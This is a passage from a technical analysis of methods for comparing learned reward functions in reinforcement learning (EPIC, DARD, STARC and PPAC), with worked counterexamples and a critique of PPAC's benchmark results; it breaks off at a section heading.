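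Wulfe and colleagues tested the idea with a reward that is correct on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. In a task where an agent avoids bouncing balls, the EPIC distance between this reward and the true one was 0.642 on transitions from random actions, and the DARD distance was zero. Policies trained on the noisy reward did at least as well as those trained on the true reward.

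On Reacher, the robot arm task, EPIC and DARD ranked two learned rewards differently. EPIC's distances from the true reward were 0.165 for a reward fitted to preferences and 0.182 for one fitted to reward labels, while DARD's were 0.064 and 0.050. Policies trained on the two rewards earned 32.8 and 82.3 respectively, so only DARD's ranking was correct. But the preference-fitted reward is the only learned reward in the two tasks that produced a clearly bad policy, so the evidence that DARD predicts performance rests mostly on one case. In the bouncing-balls task, the true reward, at distance zero, produced the lowest return, 9.6 against 10.8 to 12.2 for the others, probably because it is given only at the goal and is hard to learn from.

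DARD has its own weakness in tasks with short time steps and a smooth reward, such as negative distance to a target. All the transitions available from one state earn nearly the same reward, so the transformation leaves little except noise in the learned reward. Wulfe and colleagues found this in the maze task on which EPIC had done well, and they advise against using DARD there.

### Data with gaps

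Both canonical forms are averages over many transitions. An evaluator who can query the reward functions at will can generate these, but one who has only a log of rewards cannot fill in the transitions that are missing from it. Shaping then no longer cancels. If a reward consists only of shaping, and the evaluator computes the averages in EPIC from logged transitions, what remains is

γ²(m(s′) − M′) − γ(m(s) − M)

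where m(s) is the average potential of the states that follow s in the log, and M and M′ are the average potentials of all logged start states and next states. With full coverage all four averages are equal and the remainder is zero. With γ = 0.9, m(s′) = 8, m(s) = 3 and M = M′ = 5, it is 4.2. Two equivalent rewards could then look far apart, or two different ones could look alike because they share a large leftover.

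*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proposes the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) for logs that contain only a small fraction of the possible transitions.

### STARC: a bound in both directions

Scaling, shaping and redistributing reward over next states all leave the policy ordering intact. EPIC and DARD remove the effects of the first two but not the third, so they can assign a positive distance to two rewards that order every policy the same way. This is deliberate for EPIC, which is meant to work across environments, but it is an error for an evaluator who cares about one fixed environment.

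The STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues remove all three changes, in three steps.

1. Canonicalise. Replace each reward function by a standard representative of all those that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution. One way is to choose any policy π, compute its value V(s) from each state under the reward in question, and take E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)], with S′ drawn from the environment's transition probabilities.
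2. Normalise. Divide the result by its length, which removes the scale. (A reward that becomes zero everywhere stays as it is.)
3. Measure the distance between the two normalised functions, for example the ordinary straight-line distance.

In the earlier example, a user prefers A to B and B to C. Suppose an agent chooses one of the three at every step, and the true rewards for A, B and C are 3, 1 and −1. The candidate swaps the last two, giving 3, −1 and 1. If π chooses at random, the first step of the calculation subtracts the average reward of 1, leaving (2, 0, −2) and (2, −2, 0). Both have length 2.83, so normalising gives (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71, 0), which are a distance of 1 apart. The distance ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for exactly opposite ones.

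Skalse and colleagues also define regret more broadly. The theorem about EPIC covers only optimal policies, and here both rewards have the same one, always choosing A. But training rarely reaches the optimum. They therefore consider every pair of policies in which the second is at least as good as the first under the candidate, and find the largest share of the true range of values that could be lost by moving from the first to the second:

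worst-case regret = max (J(π₁) − J(π₂)) / (max J − min J)

In the example, a policy that splits its time equally between A and B has an average true reward of 2 and an average candidate reward of 1. Always choosing C also has a candidate reward of 1, but a true reward of −1. An agent could therefore switch from the first policy to the second without lowering its candidate reward, and lose 3 points of true reward. The best and worst policies differ by 4 points of true reward, so the worst-case regret is 75%.

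Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every STARC distance d, the worst-case regret lies between L × d and U × d for some positive constants L and U that depend on the environment. The upper bound means that a small distance guarantees low regret, whatever policy training stops at. The lower bound means that when the distance is large, the candidate would mislead on at least one pair of policies. Any other distance with both properties can differ from a STARC distance only by bounded factors, which leaves little room for a fundamentally better one. EPIC has neither bound for this kind of regret. In their experiments, STARC distances could track worst-case regret much more closely than EPIC and DARD did.

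The proofs of these guarantees assume finitely many states and actions, and the distance is valid only for the environment whose transition probabilities were used to compute it. In a large environment, computing the distance also requires estimating V for each candidate, which is much the same work as fitted Q-evaluation.

### Rankings and distances side by side

| Method | What it needs | What it ignores | What it guarantees | Work per candidate |
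|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (TAC, PPAC) | A ranked set and a reference ordering | Scale and sizes of gaps; shaping if start states match and runs are endless | Nothing beyond the ranked set | Score the stored runs |
| ERC | Stored runs and the true reward | Scale; shaping if start and end states are fixed | Nothing beyond the stored runs | Score the stored runs |
| EPIC | The true reward; both rewards on any pair of states | Scale and shaping | Upper bound on the regret of optimal policies, in any environment, given K | Seconds to hours |
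| DARD | As EPIC, plus a transition model | Scale and shaping | No regret bound | As EPIC, plus predictions from the model |
| STARC | The true reward and the transition probabilities | Everything that leaves the policy ordering unchanged | Upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, in one environment | Estimate the value of one policy |

Only rank correlation works without a true reward function, so it remains useful outside benchmarks. For distances, Gleave and colleagues suggest a partial workaround, which is to learn a good substitute for the true reward once, from a large set of human data, and measure every candidate against it. If the substitute is within ε of the truth, a candidate's distance from the truth is at most ε more than its distance from the substitute. A similar bound holds for the share of pairs reversed in a ranked set of policies. If the substitute reverses 5% of the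 pairs and a candidate reverses 10% relative to the substitute, the candidate reverses at most 15% relative to the truth, and its tau is at least 0.7 when there are no ties. This second bound applies only to policies in the set.

### Why a perfect rank correlation bounds nothing

A score bounds regret only if the worst-case regret shrinks to zero as the score approaches perfection. A rank correlation on a finite set of policies can be perfect while the worst-case regret is large.

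The three-choice example shows this even when the ranked set covers every action. Suppose the set consists of three policies that always choose A, B and C respectively. The true rewards are again 3, 1 and −1, and a new candidate gives 3, −0.9 and −1. The order is the same, so rho and tau are both 1. A policy outside the set that chooses C 97.5% of the time and A the rest averages −0.9 under the candidate, the same as always choosing B. Its true average is also −0.9, but B's is 1. An agent that moved from B to this policy would lose 1.9 of the 4 points in the true range, or about 48%, while its reward under the candidate would not change. The STARC distance is 0.50, so it does detect the fault.

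The ranking failed because it recorded only that B beats C, not by how much. The correlation also doesn't depend on rewards for transitions that never occur in the ranked set. The condition on K excludes this case from the EPIC theorem, but rank correlation has no corresponding condition.

As in the driving example, the Pearson correlation of the values reveals the disagreement, since it is 0.88 for the three policies above. The geometry behind Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that if the correlation of exact values is 1 on enough sufficiently different policies, the two rewards order every policy in that environment the same way. With |S| states and |A| actions, the number of policies required is |S|(|A| − 1) + 1, which is 3 in this example and 37 for nine states and five actions. No finite number is enough for a simulated robot with continuous states.

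## Reference orderings generated from demonstrations

Most evaluators have no true reward for ranking policies, and collecting long rankings from people is expensive. PPAC needs only pairs of trajectories in which someone has marked one as better. Wang and colleagues use these pairs to train a chain of policies meant to improve step by step from the rejected behaviour to the preferred one. They use the order of the chain as the reference ordering.

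Other methods build chains by adding noise to a cloned policy or by saving checkpoints during imitation training, but Wang and colleagues note that neither guarantees that each policy is better than the last. They claim this guarantee for their own chain, but it fails in some simple environments and requires knowing more about the expert than demonstrations usually show.

### What PPAC assumes about the data

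The two trajectories in each pair start from the same state. Wang and colleagues assume that one policy produced all the preferred trajectories and another produced all the rejected ones. They also assume that the first policy is an expert, meaning it is optimal under the unknown ground-truth reward. They justify this on the grounds that the preferred trajectories are usually the only demonstrations of good behaviour available.

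Ordinary preference data often don't fit this description. If people compare clips from several agents, a moderately skilled agent wins some comparisons and loses others, so its clips end up in both groups. The preferred group is then a mixture of policies that is unlikely to be optimal.

Wang and colleagues define one policy as preferred to another only if it has a higher value from every possible start state, so many pairs of policies are incomparable. For example, if one driver is better on dry roads and another is better on ice, neither is preferred. If a coin toss decided which of two policies was better from each of ten start states, only 0.2% of pairs would be comparable. The real share is higher, because a policy that does well from one start state usually does well from others. Still, an evaluator can't expect this definition to rank an arbitrary set of policies, so PPAC has to generate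 its own policies.

The definition can even fail to rank the expert above the rejected policy. An optimal expert does at least as well from every start state, but the two policies may tie from some states, and a single tie makes them incomparable. Wang and colleagues say that the preference follows directly from the expert's optimality, but this is true only if there are no ties.

### How PPAC builds the chain

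The method relies on the expert's Q-function, Q_E(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and letting the expert choose every action after that.

1. Learn Q_E from the preferred trajectories. Wang and colleagues use SPOIL (saddle-point offline imitation learning), an algorithm from Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*.
2. Clone the rejected policy by training a network to predict the actions in the rejected trajectories. This clone, π₁, is the first and supposedly worst policy in the chain.
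3. Update the policy repeatedly, each time making actions with a high Q_E more likely. Wang and colleagues call this Demonstration-Guided Policy Improvement (DGPI).
4. Choose K policies from the resulting sequence.
5. Rank the K policies under the candidate reward from each start state, and average Spearman's rho between these rankings and the order of the chain.

The update in the third step uses two quantities:

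V̂(s) = Σ π(a|s) · Q_E(s, a), summed over all actions a

Â(s, a) = Q_E(s, a) − V̂(s)

V̂ is the surrogate value, the expected return if the current policy chooses one action and the expert then takes over. The surrogate advantage, Â, compares a particular action with that average. The new policy is

π′(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp(Â(s, a)/α)

where ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, and α controls the size of the update. With α = 10, an action with a surrogate advantage of 0.5 has its probability multiplied by about 1.05 before rescaling, and one with −0.5 by about 0.95.

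For neural networks, Wang and colleagues approximate this update by running the current policy, weighting each action it takes by exp(Â/α), and training the next network to imitate the weighted actions. Building the chain therefore requires access to the environment but not to any reward. They choose K policies that are roughly evenly spaced in surrogate value.

The exact update has a simpler form. V̂(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. After k updates, the policy is

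π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π₁(a|s) · exp(k · Q_E(s, a)/α)

Eleven updates with α = 10 therefore give the same policy as one update with α = 10/11. All the policies lie on a single curve from the clone towards the actions with the highest Q_E, and α determines only how far apart they are.

### Does every update raise the true value?

A small example shows that an exact update does not always raise the policy's true value from every state, contrary to a proposition stated by Wang and colleagues.

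From the start state, an agent can exit for a reward of −1, which ends the run, or enter a corridor of 20 states for a reward of 0. In each corridor state, one action gives a reward of 0 and the other −0.5, and both lead to the next state. The expert enters the corridor and always takes the action with reward 0, so its value is 0. The rejected policy chooses between the two actions at random in every state. There is no discounting, and α = 10.

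The random policy has a surrogate value of −0.5 at the start, because it exits half the time and otherwise the expert takes over in the corridor. But in reality no expert takes over. The policy loses an average of 0.25 in each corridor state, or 5 over the whole corridor, so its true value is

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−5) = −3.000

One update raises the probability of entering the corridor to 0.525 and lowers the probability of taking the −0.5 in each corridor state to 0.4875. The surrogate value rises to −0.475. The true value falls:

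0.475 × (−1) + 0.525 × 20 × 0.4875 × (−0.5) = −3.034

With a discount factor of 0.99, the true value still falls, from −2.753 to −2.782. Without discounting, the first update lowers the true value in any corridor with nine or more states.

The reason is that the update changes where the policy goes as well as what it does there. A standard result, the performance difference lemma, expresses a policy's value through its mistakes:

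J(π) = J(π_E) + E[Σ γᵗ (Q_E(s_t, a_t) − V_E(s_t))]

where π_E is the expert, V_E(s) is its value from state s, and the average is over runs of π. Each term in the sum is the cost of one action if the expert took over straight afterwards. DGPI reduces the average cost in every state, by 2.5% in the corridor. But it also sends the policy into the corridor 5% more often, so the total loss there rises from 2.50 to 2.56. The improvement at the start state is too small to make up for this.

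Further updates make the policy worse before they make it better.

| Updates | Chance of entering | Chance of −0.5 in each corridor state | Surrogate value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.500 | −3.000 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.488 | −0.475 | −3.034 |
| 5 | 0.622 | 0.438 | −0.378 | −3.103 |
| 11 | 0.750 | 0.366 | −0.250 | −2.995 |
| 19 | 0.870 | 0.279 | −0.130 | −2.556 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.007 | 0.000 | −0.067 |

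The policies after 0, 5, 11, 19 and 100 updates are almost evenly spaced in surrogate value at the start, so PPAC with K = 5 could select them. The first two are in the wrong order by true value, so the ground-truth reward would score 0.9 instead of 1. In a corridor of 200 states, the policies after 5 and 11 updates are both worse than the clone, and the ground-truth reward would score 0.6.

A worse reward can score higher. A candidate that gives −1 for exiting and 0 for everything else ranks the five policies in the order of the chain, so it scores 1 however long the corridor is. But this reward does not depend on what happens in the corridor, where an agent trained on it could lose up to 10 points under the true reward with 20 states, or up to 100 points with 200 states.

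Wang and colleagues leave their proof to a supplement. The proposition as printed has no condition that excludes this example, and any valid proof would need one. Assuming that actions don't affect which states come later would be enough, for instance. Updates would then not change which states the policy visits, and a smaller average cost in every state could not lower its value.

### Why the usual proof doesn't carry over

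The proposition resembles an established result. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data*, proved that an exponential update never lowers a policy's value in any state if it uses the policy's own advantage. This compares each action with the policy's average, assuming that the same policy continues afterwards. (Their result allows the value to stay the same, whereas the proposition about DGPI requires it to rise strictly, which is impossible in a state where neither the current choice nor any later one affects the return.)

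The standard argument replaces the old policy one step at a time. Following the new policy for one step and then the old one is at least as good as following the old one throughout. The same holds at each later step, until the new policy makes every choice. DGPI instead compares one step of the new policy with one step of the old policy, followed in both cases by the expert. Repeating the argument does not help, because the expert still makes all the later choices. The supporting lemma in the PPAC paper has the same limitation, since it compares only surrogate values.

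Ross and Bagnell (2014) described this problem in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, which introduced AggreVaTe, an imitation learning algorithm that trains a policy to choose actions from which the expert would incur a low future cost. They warn that the expert's future cost can greatly underestimate the cost a weaker policy would incur. In their example, an expert driver takes a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides. The learner can't drive that road safely but could manage a longer one. Because the expert would do well on the narrow road, the algorithm sends the learner there, and the learner eventually falls off.

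Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, give an example in which AggreVaTe's policies get steadily worse. A controller acts twice and must use the same number, x, both times. Ten times the first action becomes the state at the second step, and the cost is the squared difference between that state and the second action. The best choice is x = 0. Starting from x = 1, the algorithm chooses 10, then 55, then 220, because each time it tries to match the states that earlier policies reached without accounting for how its own first action will change the state. The cost rises from 81 to 8,100, then 245,025, then about 3.9 million. When the multiplier is below one, the sequence converges to the best policy. AggreVaTe retrains on all its past data and doesn't use DGPI's exponential update, but both methods judge a policy's actions as if the expert would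 take over afterward.

### What remains of the guarantee

Each exact update still raises the surrogate value in every state, except where all the actions the policy uses have the same Q_E. If Q_E is exact and the expert is optimal, the limit of the chain is also correctly ranked highest. As the updates accumulate, almost all the probability in each state goes to the actions with the highest Q_E, so the limit is an optimal policy and no earlier policy can be better.

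This requires the clone to give some probability to an optimal action in every state, because an exponential update can't raise a probability of zero. It also can't reduce a positive probability to zero, so the chain approaches the expert but never reaches it in a finite number of updates, contrary to what Wang and colleagues state. In the corridor, the loss is still 0.067 after 100 updates.

If only the end of the chain were reliable, the reference would rank one near-optimal policy above all the others and leave the rest unordered. This is close to TAC's comparison of preferred with rejected behaviour, which Wang and colleagues consider too coarse. The finer distinctions that PPAC is meant to add depend on the middle of the chain.

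If the evaluator had an exact Q_E, they could fix this with the performance difference lemma. They would run each policy, sum Q_E(s, a) − V_E(s) along each run, and average the totals. For an optimal expert, V_E(s) is the highest Q_E in the state. The average equals the policy's true value minus the expert's, so sorting by it gives the true order from any start state. In the corridor, the clone would score −3.000 and the policy after one update would score −3.034, so the second would rank lower. The method also works for policies unrelated to DGPI.

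In fact, an exact Q_E would make the chain unnecessary. By the definition of a Q-function,

r(s, a) = Q_E(s, a) − γ · E[V_E(s′)]

where r(s, a) is the average true reward for the action and s′ is the next state. The evaluator needs access to the environment to build the chain, so they can also estimate the average over s′. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove the general version: in a known environment, a Q-function determines the reward up to redistribution over next states, which never changes the ordering of policies.

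Wang and colleagues justify their approach by saying that recovering the true reward from demonstrations is ill-posed, but recovering the expert's Q-function is possible. The equation above shows that these claims can't both be right.

### Can demonstrations reveal the expert's Q-function?

SPOIL is designed to learn a policy that performs as well as the expert. It alternates between two updates. One finds the Q-function that maximises

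E[Q(s, a) − Σ π(b|s) · Q(s, b)]

where s and a come from the expert's data and the sum is over all actions b the learner might take. This is the Q-function that makes the expert look best compared with the current learner, π. The other update makes actions with a high Q more likely for the learner.

By the performance difference lemma, the expression above equals the true performance gap between the expert and the learner when Q is the *learner's* Q-function. If the class of functions being searched contains that Q-function, the maximum is at least as large as the true gap, so a learner that brings the maximum close to zero must perform almost as well as the expert.

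Moulin and colleagues prove a bound on the performance of the policy that SPOIL returns. If the Q-function of every policy is a weighted sum of d known features, the number of expert samples needed to get within a given error grows in proportion to d (up to logarithmic factors) and to the inverse square of the error. The bound needs no assumption about the expert. SPOIL performed about as well as the leading method in tests on three simple control tasks, including Lunar Lander. But neither the theorem nor these tests show that SPOIL recovers Q_E. SPOIL returns a policy picked at random from those it produced during training, whereas PPAC discards these policies and keeps the last Q-function.

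That Q-function can be wrong. Suppose a state has three actions, the true Q_E is 10 for A, 9 for B and 0 for C, and the expert always chooses A. The data contain only A, so they can't show whether B is nearly as good or much worse. If Q may range from 0 to 10 and the learner starts by choosing at random, SPOIL's objective is highest when Q is 10 for A and 0 for both B and C.

More training makes this worse. The objective multiplies each action's Q by the expert's probability of taking that action minus the learner's. Once the learner always chooses A, every multiplier is zero and all Q-functions do equally well. The version of SPOIL with linear features always gives the Q-function the largest weights allowed, even if the learner and the expert differ only by sampling noise. The last Q-function may therefore be least reliable when the imitation has succeeded.

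Such errors can reverse the order of the chain even in a single state, where an exact Q_E would order it correctly. Suppose the learned Q-function swaps the values of B and C, giving 10 for A, 0 for B and 9 for C. Starting from a random policy, one DGPI update with α = 10 moves probability from B to both A and C. The policy's true value falls from 6.33 to 5.86, but the reference ordering ranks the updated policy higher.

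Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that this ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. The trajectories of an optimal policy show which actions are best in the states it visits, but not how much worse the others are. They barely constrain the reward in states the expert never visits. This is a serious problem for PPAC because its chain starts from the rejected policy, which may spend most of its time in such states. SPOIL's objective uses only states from the expert's data, so the learned Q-function is extrapolated in all other states.

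One harmless ambiguity in Q is that any number c(s) can be added to the values of all actions in a state s. This changes neither SPOIL's objective nor the DGPI update, since both depend only on differences in Q between actions. It also shifts every policy's surrogate value in that state by the same amount, so the spacing of the chain stays the same as long as the evaluator measures every policy on the same states.

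AggreVaTe avoids the identification problem by measuring the expert's Q-function directly. It interrupts the learner at a random moment, tries an action, then hands control to the expert and records the cost that follows. This works even for actions the expert would never take and states it would never enter. But it requires an expert who can take over on request and a measurable cost, and PPAC is meant for cases where neither is available.

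### Experts who make mistakes

Some imperfect experts are more informative than an optimal one. Suppose an expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), so that better actions are more likely but others still occur. In the three-action state, this expert would choose A 73% of the time and B 27%, a ratio of about 2.7, which corresponds to a gap of 1 in Q. C would appear about once in 30,000 choices, which shows it is much worse.

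Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that, in a known environment, such a policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. Neither changes the ordering of policies, so enough demonstrations would reveal the entire ordering over the reachable states. The evaluator must know how strongly the expert's choices depend on Q, because a careful expert facing small gaps in Q can choose actions with the same frequencies as a careless expert facing large ones.

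*IQ-Learn* (2021) uses a model of this kind, with a Q-function that includes a bonus for randomness. Its central lemma is that, for a fixed policy, every reward corresponds to exactly one such Q-function. The method can therefore search over Q-functions instead of rewards, but demonstrations don't necessarily determine a unique Q-function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that adding the same amount c(s) to the Q-value of every action in a state s doesn't change the part of the objective that fits the expert, so that part can't identify a unique reward without a further constraint.

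That remaining ambiguity would not affect DGPI, but Wang and colleagues chose SPOIL over IQ-Learn because their expert is optimal and does not act randomly. They thereby gave up the assumption that lets one infer the size of a mistake from demonstrations.

A Q-function fitted only to an expert's choices can also learn the expert's consistent bad habits. Suppose an expert driver never brakes late but always takes a detour that loses 2 points a trip. The rejected driver takes the detour on half of all trips and brakes late on one trip in ten. Braking late loses 12 points. The expert loses 2.0 points a trip and the rejected driver loses 2.2 on average, so preferring the expert is correct. But the Q-function can favour the detour as strongly as it favours braking on time.

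The chain then moves towards both habits. Partway along it, a policy takes the detour on 82% of trips and brakes late on 2.4%, losing only 1.93 points. This policy is better than the expert, but the reference ordering ranks it lower. PPAC therefore penalises the true reward for ranking the two correctly, and gives a score of 1 to a candidate that ignores the cost of the detour, because that candidate agrees with the whole chain. PPAC can thus favour rewards that omit costs the expert overlooks.

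An exact Q_E would assign a higher value to the short route than to the detour, even with the expert driving the rest of the way. The updates would therefore move away from the detour, and the chain would end at a policy better than the expert's.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PPAC depends on an accurate estimate of the expert's Q-function, and that too little comparison data undermines the guarantee of steady improvement. More data would reduce sampling noise, but it would not show how bad an action is if the expert never takes it. When a benchmark provides the true reward, an evaluator can run every policy and check whether the order of their true returns matches the order PPAC assumes.

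## What the tests of PPAC show

Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on two benchmark tasks with known true rewards. In both, the policies improved along the chain, with few errors. The tests provide much weaker evidence that PPAC can tell good reward functions from bad ones.

### The tasks and the candidate rewards

In DoorKey, an agent in a small grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. It earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit) for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. In HalfCheetah, a simulated robot earns reward for running forward and loses reward for excessive motor commands.

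For each task, Wang and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward. The finished agent supplied the preferred trajectories, and a half-trained checkpoint from the same run supplied the rejected ones. On DoorKey they used 10 random instances, each with a chain of five policies and five trajectories per policy. On HalfCheetah they used a single expert with a return of about 12,000, a chain of 20 policies and 50 trajectories per policy.

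They then scored five reward functions, which they designed to be of descending quality:

- **GroundTruth** is the true reward.
- **PotentialShaped** is the true reward with potential shaping.
- **SecondGoal-Slight** adds a small bonus for an unrelated goal, which is visiting a particular cell in DoorKey and keeping a particular height in HalfCheetah.
- **SecondGoal-Intense** makes the same bonus large.
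- **Constant** (in DoorKey) and **Random** (in HalfCheetah) are meant to carry no information.

A good method should give the first two the same score and the others progressively lower scores. In the tables below, STARC is a distance, so 0 is best, while 1 is best in the other columns. The noise and imitation columns use PPAC's scoring with chains built in two other ways.

**DoorKey, average of 10 instances**

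| Reward | STARC distance | TAC | Noise chain | Imitation chain | PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundTruth | 0.00 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| PotentialShaped | 1.32 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| SecondGoal-Slight | 1.66 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| SecondGoal-Intense | 1.73 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Constant | 1.60 | −1 | −0.91 | −0.94 | −0.94 |

**HalfCheetah**

| Reward | STARC distance | TAC | Noise chain | Imitation chain | PPAC |
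|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundTruth | 0.00 | 1 | 0.9353 | 0.9774 | 0.9873 |
| PotentialShaped | 0.67 | 1 | 0.9353 | 0.9774 | 0.9873 |
| SecondGoal-Slight | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8346 | 0.9774 | 0.7549 |
| SecondGoal-Intense | 0.81 | 1 | 0.6060 | 0.9549 | 0.5203 |
| Random | 1.89 | −1 | −0.9489 | −0.9489 | −0.9293 |

PPAC is the only method that produces the intended order on both tasks. The noise chain also produces it on HalfCheetah.

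### Three ways to build a chain

The GroundTruth row compares each chain with the policies' estimated true values, so it shows how well the chain is ordered. In DoorKey, the errors across all ten PPAC chains amount to two swaps of neighbouring policies, compared with six for the imitation chains and 17 for the noise chains. Failures like the one in the corridor example were therefore rare here.

The test conditions were favourable, though. One near-optimal policy produced all the preferred trajectories, and the rejected policy came from the same training run, so the two policies probably visited many of the same states. A harder test would use preferred trajectories from several agents, or people's choices, and a rejected policy from an agent trained on a different objective. The GroundTruth score would then show how much of the order remains.

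The noise chain follows an idea from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019). The paper's method, D-REX, clones a demonstrator and makes the clone act at random with probability ε. Raising ε from 0 to 1 gives policies that should get steadily worse. D-REX learns a reward from this ranking and trains a new agent on it. The new agent beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks.

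The theory behind the noise ranking is limited. If the clone chooses the best action with probability β, and there are many possible actions, a run of T steps contains about

T × (1 − β(1 − ε))

suboptimal actions. With β = 0.8 and T = 100, this rises from 20 without noise to 60 at ε = 0.5 and 100 at ε = 1. The calculation assumes that the states visited are independent of each other, and it counts mistakes without considering their cost. In DoorKey, a clone might get stuck repeating one action against a wall, and a few random actions could free it. Some noise would then improve the policy. Brown and colleagues did find that average performance fell almost steadily with noise on Hopper, HalfCheetah and seven Atari games. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) estimates the relation between noise and performance from data instead of relying only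 on the ranking, and reports an average improvement of 87.5% over D-REX on three robotics tasks.

Wang and colleagues tested a variant of D-REX that adds Gaussian noise of increasing size, whereas the original, by Brown and colleagues, replaces some actions with uniformly random ones. Rerunning the comparison with random actions would show whether this difference affects the results.

The imitation chain consists of checkpoints from adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's and the agent learns to fool it. The idea comes from APEC, a method for generating preferences to train rewards, described in *Improving Reward Model Generalization from Adversarial Process Enhanced Preferences* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). APEC compares only policies from widely separated stages of training, and its theoretical guarantee covers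 only such pairs. Wang and colleagues ranked all the checkpoints, including neighbours. A fairer test would leave out pairs of nearby checkpoints, as Kendall's tau allows.

On HalfCheetah, the imitation chain gave SecondGoal-Slight the same score as the true reward. The bonus in SecondGoal-Slight may have risen along with the true return, perhaps because a robot that imitates the expert better also holds its body at a more suitable height. This is likelier than Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the chain's policies were too close together in value, since a bonus reorders policies more easily when their values are close, which should have lowered the score. Plotting the bonus and the true return of each checkpoint would show whether they rose together.

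The chains also cover different ranges of ability. PPAC's chain runs from a half-trained policy to the expert, while the noise chain runs from a clone of the expert down to nearly random behaviour. Suppose the expert has a return of 12,000, the half-trained robot 6,000 and a random one about 0. Twenty evenly spaced policies would then be about 316 points apart in PPAC's chain and 632 in the noise chain. A bonus that favours the worse of two neighbours by 500 points would reverse them in the first chain but not in the second. PPAC's lower scores for the second-goal rewards could come partly from the range it covers. Choosing policies from each chain with the same spread of true returns would remove this difference in range.

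### Why the order of the second-goal rewards proves little

Any rank correlation would put GroundTruth, SecondGoal-Slight and SecondGoal-Intense in the intended order if the chain were correctly ordered. Suppose policy A has a true return 3 points higher than B's, but B earns 2 points more than A from the unrelated goal for each unit of bonus weight. The candidate ranks A first until the weight reaches 1.5, and ranks B first above that. If A earns more from the unrelated goal, the pair never reverses. Increasing the weight can therefore reverse more pairs but never restore one, so neither tau nor rho can rise.

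This holds when the evaluator scores every candidate on the same rollouts and the chain matches the true returns in those rollouts. The noise chain did not fit the pattern in DoorKey, where a small irrelevant bonus raised the score from 0.83 to 0.91, which suggests the chain was out of order. These three rewards therefore mainly test the chain. A test of whether PPAC can compare rewards would need candidates with different kinds of faults, such as one that omits a penalty and another that rewards a shortcut.

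### Rewards without information should not score −0.94

A reward that carries no information about the task should score about 0 on average. Constant and Random score close to −1, which would normally mean that they rank the policies backwards.

As explained earlier, run lengths can account for the constant reward's score if the constant was positive. Multiplying any reward by −1 reverses its ranking and changes the sign of its score, so a negative constant would score +0.94 on the same rollouts, well above SecondGoal-Slight's 0.64. Whether a positive or negative constant helps depends on the task. When Brown and colleagues trained Atari agents on +1 per time step, the agents earned moderate to good scores in most games, where surviving longer usually helps, but failed at Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can prolong the game by doing nothing.

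Run length is unlikely to explain Random's score of −0.93, because HalfCheetah runs normally all last equally long. Fresh noise at every step is also an unlikely explanation, because it would order the 20 policies at random, making so extreme a score almost impossible. Random was more probably one fixed function of states and actions. Such a function can easily rise or fall steadily along a smooth chain, so its score will often be near 1 or −1. The sign is a matter of chance, since negating the reward would have changed the score to +0.93.

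The STARC column suggests the same. In a similar experiment on Reacher, Skalse and colleagues expected a random reward to be unrelated to the true reward, which corresponds to a distance of about 1.41, and they measured 1.38. The Random reward on HalfCheetah has a distance of 1.89, closer to the maximum of 2 for exactly opposite rewards.

Scoring a thousand random rewards would show how often an uninformative reward gets a high PPAC. If scores near 1 are common among them, a PPAC of 0.9 is weak evidence that a reward is good. Extending all runs to the same length would remove this problem for constant rewards.

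### The comparisons with TAC and STARC

TAC gives the first four rewards a perfect score in both tables, but it had only two items to rank. Muslimani and colleagues define it for longer rankings. PPAC ranked five or 20 policies, so the experiment tests the effect of the number of policies more than the difference between the methods.

Computing TAC on PPAC's full chain of policies, and PPAC on only the first and last, would separate the effect of the metric from the effect of the intermediate policies. With the full chain, TAC would probably distinguish the rewards about as well as PPAC does. PPAC would still have the advantage of supplying the intermediate policies without asking anyone to rank them.

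The usual versions of STARC give distances of at most 2, so Wang and colleagues are wrong to criticise their scale as unbounded. All the values in the tables are below 2. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, halve the distance to give a range from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues also criticise STARC for not recognising PotentialShaped as equivalent to GroundTruth.

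The second criticism probably applies to the estimate, not the distance itself. The true distance should be zero, but the estimates are 1.32 and 0.67. Skalse and colleagues found the same problem on Reacher, where they estimated 0.90 for a shaped reward. They think sampling noise is the cause, because errors in either direction increase the estimated distance and so never cancel.

The constant reward is another check. If it also continues after the goal, its standard form is zero everywhere and its distance from the true reward should be exactly 1, but the estimate is 1.60. Sampling leaves a small random remainder instead of zero, and scaling this remainder to length 1 makes it look like a real reward.

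DoorKey's true reward depends on the number of steps taken, but STARC assumes that a reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state. The evaluator should therefore include the step count in the state. The grid is small enough to compute the distance exactly, and PotentialShaped's distance should then be zero if its potential at the goal is zero. On HalfCheetah, drawing more samples should bring the estimate closer to zero if noise is what keeps it above zero.

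### How precise are the scores?

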